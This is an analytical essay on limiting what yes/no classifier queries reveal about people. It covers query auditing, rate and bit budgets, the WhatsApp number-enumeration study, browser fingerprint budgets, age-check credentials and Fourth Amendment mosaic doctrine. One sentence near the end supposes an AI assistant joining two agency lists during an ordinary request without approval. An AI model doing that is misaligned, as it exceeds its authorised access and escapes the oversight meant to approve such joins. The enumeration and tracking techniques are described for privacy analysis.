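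These results concern counts over many people, while a classifier query usually concerns one person. They are also worst cases, and software can solve many such problems in practice. But approximation can fail badly even for simple questions about one person. Guria and colleagues tested a question from a study of Facebook ads about whether somebody might be interested in a local pizza parlour, based on their birth year, level of schooling and address coordinates. About 13.7 billion combinations of these facts give the answer yes. After almost a minute of computation, during which the solver ran out of time on individual steps, Anosy had found rectangles containing about 388,000 of them, or 0.003 percent. An auditor that relied on those rectangles would greatly underestimate how many possibilities remained and start refusing queries much too early.

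### Which conclusions to prevent

Requiring a minimum number of remaining possibilities doesn't guarantee that any particular fact stays hidden. A hundred possible locations may all be inside the same hospital, and a hundred possible medical records may all contain an HIV diagnosis.

A definition called epistemic privacy rules out answers that could make a querier more confident that a protected fact is true, but allows answers that lower that confidence. Suppose 10 percent of people have diabetes, half of those who do are over 60, and the protected fact is that a certain woman has diabetes. The querier asks whether she either doesn't have diabetes or is over 60. A yes lowers the probability that she has diabetes from 10 percent to 5.3 percent, so it is allowed. A no shows that she has diabetes and is 60 or younger.

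The definition was designed for judging answers after they have been given. If an auditor used it to decide whether to answer, and refused only when the true answer was no, the refusal would reveal that the woman has diabetes. So an auditor that decides in advance has to refuse the question for everyone.

If the protected fact is that somebody committed fraud, the rule forbids a fraud classifier from giving the answer the agency is looking for. The agency would have to accept that a flag reveals fraud and protect other facts, such as illness or religion. The auditor would then check whether a fraud flag makes any of those facts more likely.

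Whether an answer reveals a protected fact depends on what the querier already believes. Somebody who has heard that the only diabetic in an office is also its only smoker can learn who has diabetes by asking about smoking. An auditor that assumes nothing about the querier's beliefs can allow an answer only if it rules out the protected fact or if everyone without that fact would have got the same answer. Hardly any useful question meets this standard, so an auditor has to assume something about what queriers know.

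### Auditing an opaque classifier

The auditing described so far assumes the auditor can work out which records produce which answer. Anosy does this by analysing each question's code before the program runs. Guria and colleagues think it is possible to analyse new questions while the program is running, but only with a great deal of computation. The questions must also be simple calculations on whole numbers, or on data that converts easily to them, such as categories. The researchers left text and floating-point numbers, the kind of decimal numbers neural networks use, to future work. So Anosy could not audit even a small neural network that classifies messages as spam or not spam.

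Researchers in neural-network verification study a related problem, preimage approximation, which means finding sets of inputs that provably lead to a given output. Their methods typically divide the possible inputs into regions and prove what the network does in each. This can work for small networks with a few numerical inputs, such as aircraft collision-avoidance systems. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and a language model that searches a person's messages may read thousands of words at once.

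The rule of 100 possibilities would not work for text even if an auditor could list every collection of messages that would lead a language model to say yes to "is this person cheating on their taxes?" The list would be enormous, and a hundred entries might contain the same confession with different punctuation, so the rule would almost never block a question, no matter how much the querier had learned. The auditor would instead have to group the messages by the facts they reveal and estimate how likely each group is, which is a much vaguer task than counting points on a grid.

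An auditor could estimate how much the answers reveal without understanding the classifiers, by running all the approved ones on messages from consenting people and counting how many people get each sequence of answers. If 2 percent of the sample gets the same three answers, about 2 percent of the population probably would too. But samples become useless as the answers accumulate. If nobody in a random sample of 10,000 gets a certain sequence, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that it fits no more than about 0.03 percent of the population, which in a country of ten million could be one person or 3,000. Twenty balanced, independent yes-or-no questions have about a million possible sequences of answers, so the sample would miss most of them.

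To learn from a sample how answers are related to protected facts, the auditor would also need to know those facts about the people in it. The sample would probably miss a hidden function that reacts only to a particular person or a very small group.

The auditor must also model what the querier already knows. In the restaurant example, the system assumes that the chain starts with no idea where the person is. Suppose the chain already knows that the person is on a street where the vertical coordinate is 150. It asks about the branches at (200, 200) and (300, 200), and the system answers both questions because thousands of points would remain on the grid. But the only point on that street within 100 units of both branches is (250, 150). If both answers are yes, the chain knows exactly where the person is, while the auditor still counts thousands of possible locations.

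The auditor's guarantee holds only if its assumptions about the querier are right. If the querier is an agency that already has bank records, travel data and the contents of a few seized phones, nobody outside the agency could be confident in those assumptions. Differential privacy does not have this weakness, because its limit on how far the odds can shift holds whatever the querier knows beforehand.

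Finally, the auditor needs a record of everything people have learned from the same data. Dwork and colleagues treat colluding queriers as a single querier, so the record must cover all of their answers. It must contain the answers themselves, or the set of possibilities they leave, whereas the ledger for a privacy budget could store only totals. The record therefore amounts to a profile of the person, and anyone who stole it would learn at once what the auditor had been trying to keep each querier from putting together.

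If the auditor can't tell which records produce a yes, then to be completely safe it must assume the next answer might fit just one record, and so refuse every question. A practical fallback for any classifier is to count each yes/no answer as one full bit and stop after a fixed number. The refusals reveal nothing, because they depend only on how many questions the querier has asked.

The fallback gives a guarantee about most people, but not about every person. Ten answers can divide a population of one million into at most 1,024 groups. Together, the groups with fewer than 100 people contain at most about 101,000 people, so at least 89 percent of the population must share their answers with 99 or more others. With five answers, the figure is over 99.6 percent.

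But an auditor can't tell from the count who belongs to the small groups. The person at (300, 200) has used two bits, like everyone else who answered the same two questions. If the auditor looked up who was in a small group and refused further questions only about those people, the refusals would reveal that their answers were unusual.

### Checking the log afterwards

Shmatikov distinguishes auditing before each answer from auditing a collection of past queries and answers. An auditor who works afterwards can use the true answers without leaking anything, because the querier already has them. This auditor also refuses no queries, so the querier can't infer anything from refusals. But the audit can only detect a disclosure after it has happened.

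In *Auditing SQL Queries*, Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008) consider an auditor who has a batch of past database queries and a description of data that should have stayed confidential. They compare several definitions of a suspicious batch, which differ in what disclosures they are guaranteed to detect and in how hard they are to check. The auditor again has to choose between a test that misses some disclosures and one that may take too long to run.

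Most log reviews are simpler and check whether each query had a proper reason. The FBI's use of data collected under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a well-documented case. Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, authorised agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. These included their messages with Americans, and FBI staff could search the data for an American's name or email address.

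Justice Department lawyers review samples of these searches. An April 2022 court opinion, released in 2023, describes a batch search an FBI analyst ran on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to meet the legal standard. The reviewers would have had a much harder time finding this without a log.

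The number of such searches has fallen steeply. According to annual reports by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI ran about 119,000 searches for information about Americans in the year to November 2022, about 57,000 the next year and about 5,500 in the year to November 2024. Fewer searches probably mean less intrusion overall, but the total doesn't show how much the FBI learned about any one person. The 5,500 searches could have covered 5,500 people once each or 110 people 50 times each.

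FBI searches can return whole messages, so a single search may reveal far more than a classifier query. A harmful series of classifier queries would be harder to recognise. If an agency asked 50 properly approved questions about one man, even a reviewer who checked every entry would find no violation.

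## Rate limits and limits counted in bits

A simple cap on the number of questions would have stopped that agency long before its fiftieth, without anyone having to judge what the answers revealed together. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler claims that a limited query budget constrains the scale of abuse and that rate controls "can block mass surveillance". Whether rate controls do so depends on what they count.

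### One question about everyone, or every question about one person

An agency limited to 1,000 one-bit questions a day would need 27 years to ask one question about each person in a country of ten million, so the limit blocks mass surveillance in the usual sense. But the agency could also use a whole day's questions on one man. A thousand answers are about thirty times as many as it needs to single out anyone alive, and at five answers per letter, it could spell out 200 letters of his messages.

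A sensible agency would mix the two. On the first day it could ask about 1,000 people a question that returns a yes for 1 percent of them, and on the second day ask 100 questions about each of the ten people flagged. By repeating this two-day cycle for a year, it could build detailed profiles of the roughly 1,800 people it found most interesting.

A limit for each person has the opposite weakness. One question per person per month allows only 12 bits a year about anyone, but it lets the agency ask about all ten million people every month. That comes to 120 million answers a year, about 330 times as many as the daily limit allows. After two years and nine months, the agency has 33 answers about everyone in the country.

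| Limit | Most people the agency can ask about in a year | Most answers about one person in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions a day | 365,000 | 365,000 |
| One question per person per month | 10 million | 12 |
| Both limits | 365,000 | 12 |
| Both limits, for each of ten agencies that share answers | 3.65 million | 120 |

A rate limit also doesn't cap the total number of queries, so it protects facts that change quickly much better than facts that don't. Someone who can ask where a person is only once a month can't follow their movements, because each answer is out of date within hours. But a date of birth doesn't change, so someone who finds it by halving the possible dates with each question will still have it after sixteen questions, or sixteen months. Religion and chronic illness are more like a date of birth than a location, because they seldom change.

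### Three and a half billion answers from WhatsApp

WhatsApp's service depends on contact discovery, in which a user's phone uploads the numbers in its address book and the server answers yes or no to whether each one has a WhatsApp account. Anyone can put any number in an address book, so WhatsApp's main defence against someone checking every number in the world is to limit how many each user can check.

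Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) describe two earlier tests of this defence in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*. In 2012, Schrittwieser and colleagues checked 10 million numbers in less than two and a half hours and found 21,095 accounts. Hagen and colleagues (2021) checked 50.5 million numbers, a tenth of all US phone numbers, in 34 days and found 5 million accounts.

Gegenhuber and colleagues expected WhatsApp to block them quickly. They used five accounts and one university server, and made no attempt to hide their activity. They sent queries straight to WhatsApp's servers with open-source software instead of the official app. Each session could check 7,000 numbers a second, and five sessions together checked over 100 million an hour, about 1,600 times as fast as Hagen and colleagues. Between December 2024 and April 2025, Gegenhuber's team checked 63 billion plausible mobile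 numbers and found 3.5 billion accounts. The only interruption was a temporary ban, which they attribute to their own mistake.

The researchers found accounts in China, Myanmar and North Korea, which ban WhatsApp, so even the one bit revealing that someone has an account could put that person in danger. Each yes also allowed further queries, which returned the account's encryption keys and any profile picture or short text the user had left public. The keys came with identifying numbers that iPhones and Android phones generate differently, so the researchers could infer which type of phone the person had.

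WhatsApp told the researchers that their way of collecting the data had "exceeded our intended limits", but nothing had enforced those limits, and it took over a year to change this. The researchers first warned WhatsApp's owner, Meta, in September 2024 that the servers had little or no rate limiting. In April 2025 they reported that they had checked phone numbers on a huge scale, and Meta closed the report as "not applicable". Meta began working with them at the end of August 2025, days before they planned to publish, and by early October they could confirm that new limits worked.

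WhatsApp now estimates how many different accounts each user has asked about and caps that number over the lifetime of the user's account. A strict cap on queries would have blocked people who were doing nothing wrong, because ordinary phones ask about the same contacts again and again. The estimate comes from a probabilistic data structure, which can approximate the number of distinct items without storing a list of them.

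This is a better design than a daily limit, because waiting doesn't get around it. With classifier queries, though, an agency that had used up its lifetime allowance of people could still ask any number of new questions about everyone already on its list. WhatsApp can ignore that gap because its question is always the same.

A cap per account also depends on how easily someone can get more accounts. With a lifetime cap of 10,000 numbers, checking all 63 billion candidates would take 6.3 million accounts, which is probably too many for anyone to get, but checking a list of a million government employees would take only 100. The 2025 study can't show how well the new cap would work against someone with many accounts, because it needed only five. The precedents in *Security without Dystopia* avoid this problem. The United States and the Soviet Union limited how often each could fly surveillance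 aircraft over the other's military facilities or inspect its missile sites, and neither could get around the limits by posing as another country.

A cap also protects less when the querier can avoid wasted questions. Austria has about 9 million people and over 500 billion possible mobile numbers. Gegenhuber and colleagues used known numbers to work out which blocks were in use, which left 480 million to check, about a thousandth of the total. An agency that already has somebody's bank records can narrow its questions in the same way.

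Even slow collection yields useful data if the answers stay accurate long enough. About six years after a Facebook data set was scraped, nearly half of its phone numbers still belonged to active WhatsApp accounts.

Better cryptography could have protected the profile pictures and short texts. Signal, another messaging app, encrypts such data and shares the key only with contacts the user has messaged. But encryption would not have hidden which numbers have accounts. Some contact discovery protocols hide the address book from WhatsApp, but whoever submits the numbers still learns which ones have accounts. Gegenhuber and colleagues note that such protocols need their own limits on how often people run them and how many numbers they submit.

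### Google's budget for browser fingerprints

A bit budget directly limits the depth of a profile by capping the total number of bits released about a person. Google proposed one for web browsers. Websites can recognise a browser without cookies by reading its language, screen size, fonts and similar characteristics. This practice, called fingerprinting, is a simple example of composition, because many people share each characteristic but few share the whole combination.

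Under Google's *Privacy Budget* proposal, the browser would estimate how many bits each characteristic reveals and add up the bits revealed to each site. Once a site exceeded its budget, it would get an error or a vague answer. The aim was to keep the total too low to identify anyone, except perhaps as a member of a large group.

*Technical Comments on Privacy Budget* (Rescorla, 2021) gives Mozilla's reasons for doubting that the proposal would work. One is that the budget would have to be small. There are roughly 2^32 internet users, and Rescorla thought each fingerprint should probably fit at least 256 of them, which leaves at most 24 bits. Since some fingerprints are much rarer than others, the safe figure is lower. Yet browsers send some information with every request, before a site asks for anything. By one estimate, the text that describes the browser and operating system conveys 9.8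 bits on average, and the preferred languages another 4.9.

The browser would also need to know how many bits each answer reveals. If it counted the average for a characteristic, it would count too few bits whenever a site came across a rare value, just as an average understates what a rare positive flag reveals. Counting the bits for the actual value would require every browser to have an up-to-date table of how common each value is. Sites would also reach the limit sooner with unusual users, so a page might work for most people and fail for someone with a rare set-up.

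Deducting bits from a budget according to a classifier's actual answer would itself leak information. Suppose a yes about a rare disease used 10 bits and a no used almost none. If several agencies shared the budget, an agency whose query was refused early could infer that another agency's classifier had found something rare.

Correlations between characteristics make the total bit count even less reliable. Anyone who knows a screen's width can often guess its height, so counting both in full counts much of the same information twice. To get the total right, the browser would need to know how common every combination of values is. Rescorla considers a table of these frequencies impractically large, and points out that the browser's maker would have to fingerprint its own users to compile it.

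He also expected the budget to break websites unpredictably. Pages commonly load scripts from other companies, and one of these could use up the budget before the page read something it needed. The order in which scripts ran might depend on the network connection, so the same page could work on one visit and fail on the next. Order would also matter under a bit budget for classifier queries, because an agency that had used up a person's budget on routine checks could not ask an urgent question later.

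His last objection, which he credits to Snyder and Livshits in *Brave, Fingerprinting, and Privacy Budgets*, is that a budget's refusals can give companies a new way to track people. Suppose a browser has 40 characteristics that each reveal one bit, and the budget is 10 bits. On the first visit, a tracking company reads 10 characteristics chosen at random, which uses up the budget. On later visits the browser still answers those 10, because repeated reads don't count against the budget, and refuses the other 30. There are about 850 million ways to choose 10 characteristics out of 40, so the pattern of refusals works like a serial number of almost 30 bits, which the company gets in addition to the 10 bits of answers.

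A cap on the number of answers doesn't reveal which questions were asked earlier if every question, including a repeat, uses up one bit. The leak appears when the system treats repeats differently from new questions. Suppose several agencies share a person's bit budget, and the system repeats old answers for free. Once the budget is empty, a welfare agency could try a list of questions. If only the one about tax fraud gets an answer, the agency learns that somebody has already asked it.

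Google's proposal is no longer active. Rescorla acknowledged that he was criticising an outline, and his argument doesn't show how often real sites would have failed. His objections about rare values and correlations apply to any budget that counts estimated information, and the estimates would be even harder to make for an opaque classifier.

### Charging for the number of possible answers

Another Google system, Shared Storage, avoided these estimates. It let a company save data in a browser across different websites, such as which of the company's ads a person had already seen. With a function called selectURL, a script in an isolated part of the browser could use the data to choose one of several web addresses, and the browser would display the chosen page without revealing to the surrounding site which one it was. Barnes, an engineer on the project, explained that a choice among n addresses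 can carry up to log₂(n) bits of information from other sites, which could leak if the user clicked through to a new page.

According to Google's *Select a URL with Shared Storage*, the browser deducted exactly log₂(n) bits for such a click. A choice among eight addresses used 3 of the 12 bits each company had per day. If a company had too few bits left, the browser showed the first address on the list, regardless of the stored data. Each page load was also limited to 6 bits for one company and 12 for all companies together. Google's *Select URL overview* describes these as additional limits for the period before the browser fully enforced isolation of the displayed page.

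The number of bits counted against the limit depends only on how many answers are possible, not on how common each one is or how it relates to earlier answers. If seven of the eight addresses almost never come up, the answer still counts as 3 bits against the company's limit. This is often more than the answer discloses, but never less, and the method works even if nobody understands the script. The same upper limit applies to k answers from an opaque classifier.

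The rule still had to cover everything a company could influence. At first, a script that failed counted as only 1 bit toward the limit, and the browser fell back on the first address. A company that wanted the first address anyway could make its script fail on purpose and use 1 bit instead of 3. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, changed the rule so that a failure counted as much as a success.

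Karlin (2024) described a change that exempted repeated queries from the limit. A company could give a query a name, and if it reused that name during the same page load, it got the same answer and the query counted only once. This is safe because the second answer discloses nothing new.

The daily reset was a bigger weakness. A company could have stored a 33-bit number in the browser, long enough to single out anyone in the world, and released 3 bits per click over eleven clicks. With four clicks a day, it would finish on the third day, provided it could tell that the clicks came from the same person. The limit made tracking slower and dependent on clicks. That may be enough to discourage advertisers who want to recognise everyone immediately, but it would not stop an agency that was interested in one person and could wait a month.

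Google is retiring both selectURL and Shared Storage. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) attributed the decision to low adoption and to companies' feedback on the expected value of a group of technologies that included these two. The retirement therefore isn't evidence that the bit limits failed, though the technologies were used too little to provide strong evidence that the limits worked.

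### How many age checks reveal an age

One can count exactly what yes/no answers about age reveal. Digital driving licences let people prove that they are old enough for something without showing their date of birth. A draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5 (ISO, 2020) defined yes/no answers of the form "over N" for any N from 0 to 99. The device that checks the licence, called a reader, requests a threshold and gets the nearest true answer at or above it. The licence should return "false" only for the exact threshold requested.

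This rule can disclose more than the reader needs. Suppose a licence contains answers only for 18, 21 and 65, and a bar in a place where the drinking age is 19 asks whether a 40-year-old customer is over 19. The bar learns that the customer is over 21. To avoid this, issuers can include more thresholds. AAMVA's *Mobile Driver's License Implementation Guidelines*, written for licensing authorities in North America, recommend an answer for every age in a range that covers most licence holders. Their example range of 16 to 85 requires 70 answers.

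The longer list works better when a reader asks one question and worse when it asks several. A 25-year-old's licence returns "true" for over 25 and "false" for over 26, which together give the exact age. A doorman who has guessed the age correctly needs only these two answers. Someone with no guess needs at most seven, because 70 thresholds divide people into 71 groups and seven yes/no answers can distinguish 128.

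Age also shows that the number of answers can be a crude measure of disclosure. All 70 answers together carry at most 6.2 bits, since only 71 combinations are possible. Counting one bit per answer would overstate the total more than elevenfold. But even a two-bit limit would be too high if the reader had already guessed the age.

The draft's clause on age answers doesn't limit how many thresholds a reader may request. The published version, ISO (2021), kept a clause with the same title, though its details may differ. The North American guidelines rely on consent to protect the licence holder. The app must show what data the reader wants and whether the reader intends to keep it, and the holder decides what to share. A reader could also ask for the exact age or date of birth, which the licence contains, so combining thresholds would be useful mainly against people who would refuse those requests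 but see nothing wrong with a few questions about being "over" some age.

A per-reader limit would be hard to enforce. AAMVA's guidelines do not allow a licence to withhold standard data, such as age answers, until the reader identifies itself. According to the guidelines, if a reader requests the holder's photograph and the holder agrees to share any data, the photograph must be included. A reader that stores faces could then recognise returning holders and collect one age threshold per visit.

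Repeating a single question can also reveal a birthday. If a shop checks whether a customer is over 21 each time she comes in, the answer eventually changes from false to true, and the shop learns roughly when she was born. In the ISO draft, the answers are correct as of a date in the signed licence data, so the precision of the shop's estimate depends on how often the issuer renews those data.

European designs for online age checks limit what repeated questions can reveal mostly by storing less data. Under the EU's *Age Verification Profile*, an app stores proof that its user is over 18 and no other personal data, so a website that asks a thousand times gets the same bit each time. The dating apps that discarded exact locations were safe for the same reason. In both cases, nobody has to count questions or know who is asking, and the EU profile doesn't require websites to identify themselves.

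The proof can still help websites recognise a user. In the profile's example, the proof comes with a signature, a cryptographic key and a time of issue exact to the second, so two websites that received the same proof could match it. The profile therefore recommends, but doesn't require, that apps support zero-knowledge proofs, so they don't have to send the stored proof.

*Implementing age verification with Danish digital identity wallet*, from Denmark's digital government agency (Digst), lists thresholds such as 13, 15, 16 and 18 for the country's planned app, and a website may request several at once. These four thresholds divide people into five age groups. An adult who answers all four reveals only that they are at least 18, but a 15-year-old reveals their exact age. The closely spaced thresholds therefore disclose more about children, whom age checks are supposed to protect, than about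 adults.

The Danish app gets many copies of the proof and uses each one only once, so websites can't match users by comparing proofs. This makes it harder to collect a person's answers for different age thresholds over several visits, or to notice a birthday. Single-use proofs don't help when people log in, because a social network can save every answer under the user's account.

### Using both kinds of limit

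An agency that reads messages can't reduce its data to one threshold, so it would need a cap on the number of queries as well as a cap on the bits released about each person. If a regulator allows an agency 100,000 one-bit answers a year and no more than five, ever, about the same person, the agency can ask one question about each of 100,000 people or five about each of 20,000. The query cap limits how many people it can ask about in a year, and the bit cap limits how much it can learn about each of them. A lifetime bit cap is much stricter than one that renews every year, which could give the agency 35 answers about someone after seven years.

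Neither cap depends on how sensitive a question is, so five answers about HIV, abortion, sexual orientation, religion and suicidal thoughts would use up as much of the limit as five about parking fines. The regulator could make sensitive questions count for more, for example by counting one about HIV as all five bits. That would keep the agency from combining the answer with others, but the agency would still learn from that one answer whether the person has HIV.

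Both caps also depend on knowing who is asking. If the agency can register under ten names, it gets a million answers a year and fifty about each person. If all queriers shared the same five answers about each person, false names would not raise the total. But someone who wanted to shield a suspect could use up all five on trivial questions, as can happen with a shared privacy budget.

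## Approving a set of questions and controlling how answers are joined

A cap on queries or bits applies the same way to five answers about illness as to five about parking fines. A reviewer who reads the whole list of questions can see the difference. The reviewer can also ask who will hold each answer and what they may combine it with, which matters even when there are only five questions.

### Five agencies and 32 combinations

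Suppose a country has ten million people, and five of its agencies each get approval to run one yes/no classifier on everyone's data. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the classifiers are always right and the five traits they detect are independent.

| Agency | Approved question | People who get a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Does this person show signs of undeclared income? | 500,000 |
| Welfare | Does this person live with a partner? | 5 million |
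| Health | Does this person show signs of opioid dependence? | 100,000 |
| Immigration | Was this person born abroad? | 1 million |
| Police | Was this person at last month's demonstration, where a building burned? | 200,000 |

While the answers stay separate, each agency can sort the country into only two groups, and the smallest group any agency has contains 100,000 people. If somebody joins the five lists, each person has one of 32 possible combinations of answers. About 83 percent of people still share their combination with millions of others, because they have either no yes answers or only a yes for living with a partner. But 12 of the combinations fit fewer than 1,000 people each, and only about five people have a yes for all five questions.

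The agencies already know people's names, so the danger is that officials could join lists to answer questions nobody approved. The joined lists would show which 2,000 or so demonstrators have signs of opioid dependence, and which 1,000 or so foreign-born demonstrators have signs of undeclared income. An official could threaten the second group with prosecution or deportation. The agencies release five bits about each person whether or not anyone joins the lists, so a bit budget would treat both cases the same.

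A reviewer could consider all 26 combinations of two or more questions from a set of five. A sixth question would add 31 combinations, and a set of 20 questions has over a million.

### A closed list of questions

A closed list fixes every question in advance. For the list to be useful, its approval must also fix the model version, the exact prompt, the possible outputs and how often agencies may ask. Agencies then can't make up questions to work out a birth date or spell out a name. Reviewers can also test the entire list on a sample of people and drop any question that creates very small groups or predicts a trait the agencies have no legitimate reason to know.

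A closed list of questions can still include a classifier with a hidden function, or a question as vague as "is there anything here that deserves attention?" It also tends to grow, like the lists of targets in the message-scanning proposals that Matthew Green described. In the example above, five reviewers could each approve a closed list of one question without considering the 32 possible combinations of answers.

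*Security without Dystopia* suggests another limit reviewers could add, a time window that gives investigators data about active threats but seals historical records. A classifier that can read only last month's messages can't reveal an illness someone mentioned five years ago.

### Answers under separate pseudonyms

Agencies can't easily join their lists if each one identifies people by different numbers. In Austria, the government gives each resident a secret source number and uses a one-way calculation to derive a different identifier for each area of administration, such as tax or health. Officials in one area can't work out the identifiers that another area uses, which prevents routine matching. This system suits agencies that only need statistics. A health agency, for example, can plan clinics without knowing who is dependent on opioids.

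But a tax agency needs a name to investigate someone. Once two agencies have named the people they flagged, they can compare the names. They may also be able to match records by birth date and postcode, and whoever holds the source numbers can link all the records.

Data without names can still identify a person, as the investigation of a Virginia bank robbery described in *Chatrie v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) shows. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about phones near a crime scene. Google first provided the locations of all phones within 150 metres of the bank during one hour, without names. Officers picked some of those phones, and Google provided two hours of movements for each, also without names. Officers then narrowed the list again and received three people's names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten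 minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area right afterwards. When a record of movements ends at someone's house, anyone who can look up the address may be able to find the name without Google.

### Deleting answers that people can copy

If an agency deletes each answer after using it and no copies exist, nobody can join that answer to another one years later or steal it in a subsequent break-in. Trask and colleagues use the term "copy problem" for the fact that whoever receives a bit of information also gains control over its use, and usually only the law restrains misuse. They write that the problem can never truly be solved. One-bit answers are an extreme case because an official can remember them. The consequences of an answer can also reveal it. If the tax agency deletes a flag but keeps the file of the audit that followed, anyone who reads the file can guess what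 the flag was.

The law can require people who hold copies to delete them too. Germany removes records of completed personal insolvencies from its public register after six months, but SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency, used to keep its copies for three years. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that credit agencies may not keep such data longer than the public register does. Regulators can enforce such a rule against a well-known company they can inspect, but it would be much harder to enforce against a secretive agency.

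Deleting answers also has a drawback for the people they describe, because someone who wants to challenge a wrong flag needs a record of it. Auditors need that record too. As long as the messages still exist, an agency with a valid approval can run the classifier again, so moving the underlying data out of reach may achieve more than deleting answers. In July 2025 Google began storing location histories on users' own devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer respond to geofence warrants for them.

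### Who may add a question or a join

*Security without Dystopia* also proposes multi-key permissions, which require several parties to agree before anyone can take a sensitive step. Cryptographers can split a key among five people so that any three can use it together but any two learn nothing about it. If the system accepts a new prompt only when it is signed with this key, neither a corrupt official nor an agency can add a question alone.

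The method fails if one minister appoints three of the five keyholders, or if the keyholders approve every request without scrutiny. The keyholders also see only a description of what an opaque classifier does. Trask and colleagues warn of a "recursive oversight problem", in which an overseer who can see the data becomes another person who could misuse it. The keys control only future questions, so they cannot stop agencies from comparing answers they already have.

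To control how answers are joined, the system would need a rule that treats each join as a new question, with its own approval. The United States has had a partial version since 1988. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, a federal agency needs a written agreement, approved by an internal board, before it can match its records with another agency's to check who qualifies for benefits. The agreement lasts at most 18 months and can be extended by one year. Before cutting anyone's benefits, the agency must normally verify the match independently and give the person a chance to respond. But the act exempts many matches for tax, law enforcement and counterintelligence, which are among the most worrying.

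One magistrate approved all three steps of the geofence warrant at once, and officers then chose, without further approval, whose movements and names they would get. The Supreme Court left it to a lower court to decide whether every step was lawful.

A join can also happen without anyone recording it. An official with legitimate access to two lists can compare them in a spreadsheet. An AI assistant with access to both might join them while answering an ordinary request, without anyone thinking to ask for approval.

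### Dogs that detect only contraband

American courts have considered searches that reveal a single bit. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court said that letting a trained dog sniff a traveller's luggage is not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The dog reveals only whether the bag contains illegal drugs. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied this to a car that police had stopped for speeding. The Court reasoned that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in contraband, so a technique that can reveal only contraband doesn't violate such an interest. Justice Souter objected in his dissent that dogs make mistakes, and cited tests in which they gave false alarms 12.5 to 60 percent of the time.

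In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the police took a drug dog to the front porch of a house. The dog's answer was as narrow as before, but the Court ruled that this was a search because the officers had physically entered the area around a home to gather evidence, which visitors have no implied permission to do.

Few of the proposed classifier queries fit the reasoning in *Place*. A perfect detector of child abuse images would come close, because possessing them is a crime. But most hate speech is legal in the United States, and a tax fraud classifier has to process information about lawful finances too. A dog also smells the air outside a bag, whereas a classifier has to process the contents of a phone, which police generally need a warrant to search.

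*Chatrie* makes it harder to argue that an answer is too small to matter. The government argued that two hours of location data revealed too little to count as a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, replied that Fourth Amendment protection doesn't depend on the quality or quantity of the information. She repeated an earlier example of an officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug. The case concerned location data, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on one-bit answers from an AI classifier.

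### Single steps and the whole picture

Courts traditionally judged each step of an investigation separately, so an investigation was a search only if at least one of its steps was. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., instead judged 28 days of police GPS tracking of a man's car as a whole. The judges gave the example of a woman's visit to a gynaecologist, which reveals little alone but suggests she is pregnant if she goes to a baby supply shop a few weeks later. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, discussed this approach, which he had named the mosaic theory. Under this theory, a series of steps can be a search even if no single step is.

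The Supreme Court decided the GPS case, *United States v. Jones* (2012), on other grounds, but five justices accepted some form of the theory in separate opinions. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that getting seven days of phone location records from a wireless company was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their movements. It left open whether getting records for a shorter period would also be a search.

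Kerr thought that courts should reject the mosaic theory, although he considered the concerns behind it legitimate. To apply it, judges would have to decide how much surveillance makes a mosaic, which methods count towards it, whether to group the work of different officers and investigations, and how a warrant could describe such a search. He expected the technology to be obsolete by the time courts settled these questions, and he feared that the theory would discourage legislators from passing better rules. If the Fourth Amendment had to cover more, he wanted courts to declare that certain individual steps are always searches.

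Bellovin (2014), in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment*, replied to two of these points on behalf of a group of computer scientists and lawyers. Experiments had shown that software could predict people's ethnicity, and whether they had a partner, from location data alone, so mosaics do exist. He also proposed a tentative limit of one week, because where a person is today is a good predictor of where they will be a week from now. He conceded that the research didn't settle whether courts should adopt the theory. The limit would be hard to extend to classifier queries, because no similar weekly pattern suggests how many answers about tax, health and politics are too many.

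*The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) cites Kerr's observation that, after *Carpenter*, some lower courts had accepted the mosaic theory and others had rejected it. *Chatrie* went a long way towards Kerr's preferred solution by treating the collection of even two hours of phone location data as a search, although Kerr had supported the government in his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026). In a footnote about how a time limit would work, Kagan asked whether police who could get six hours of data without a warrant could get six more after a half-hour break, and whether parallel state and federal investigations would double the allowance. Privacy budgets raise the same problems if they renew or if each agency has its own.

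Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that *Chatrie* may mean the practical end of the mosaic theory, since courts need not add up steps that are already searches. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* considers the decision narrow and incremental. The narrow reading seems safer for joined answers. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they share with a business, such as a bank. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* made exceptions for phone locations. Justice Alito asked in his dissent where the boundary now lies, and thought that search histories and payment logs were still unprotected. If he is right, no single request for such records is a search, and only something like the mosaic theory could limit how many records an agency joins.

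The law is also unsettled on whether the government needs new approval to search data it already holds. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a decision unsealed in January 2025, a federal judge ruled that the FBI ordinarily needs a warrant to search intercepted messages for an American's communications, even if the interception was lawful.

### Profiling in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with joining more directly, because it covers what organisations do with data they already have. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example to analyse or predict their health, economic situation, reliability, behaviour or movements. Using most of the five agencies' classifiers would probably count as profiling on its own, and joining their answers to assess someone almost certainly would.

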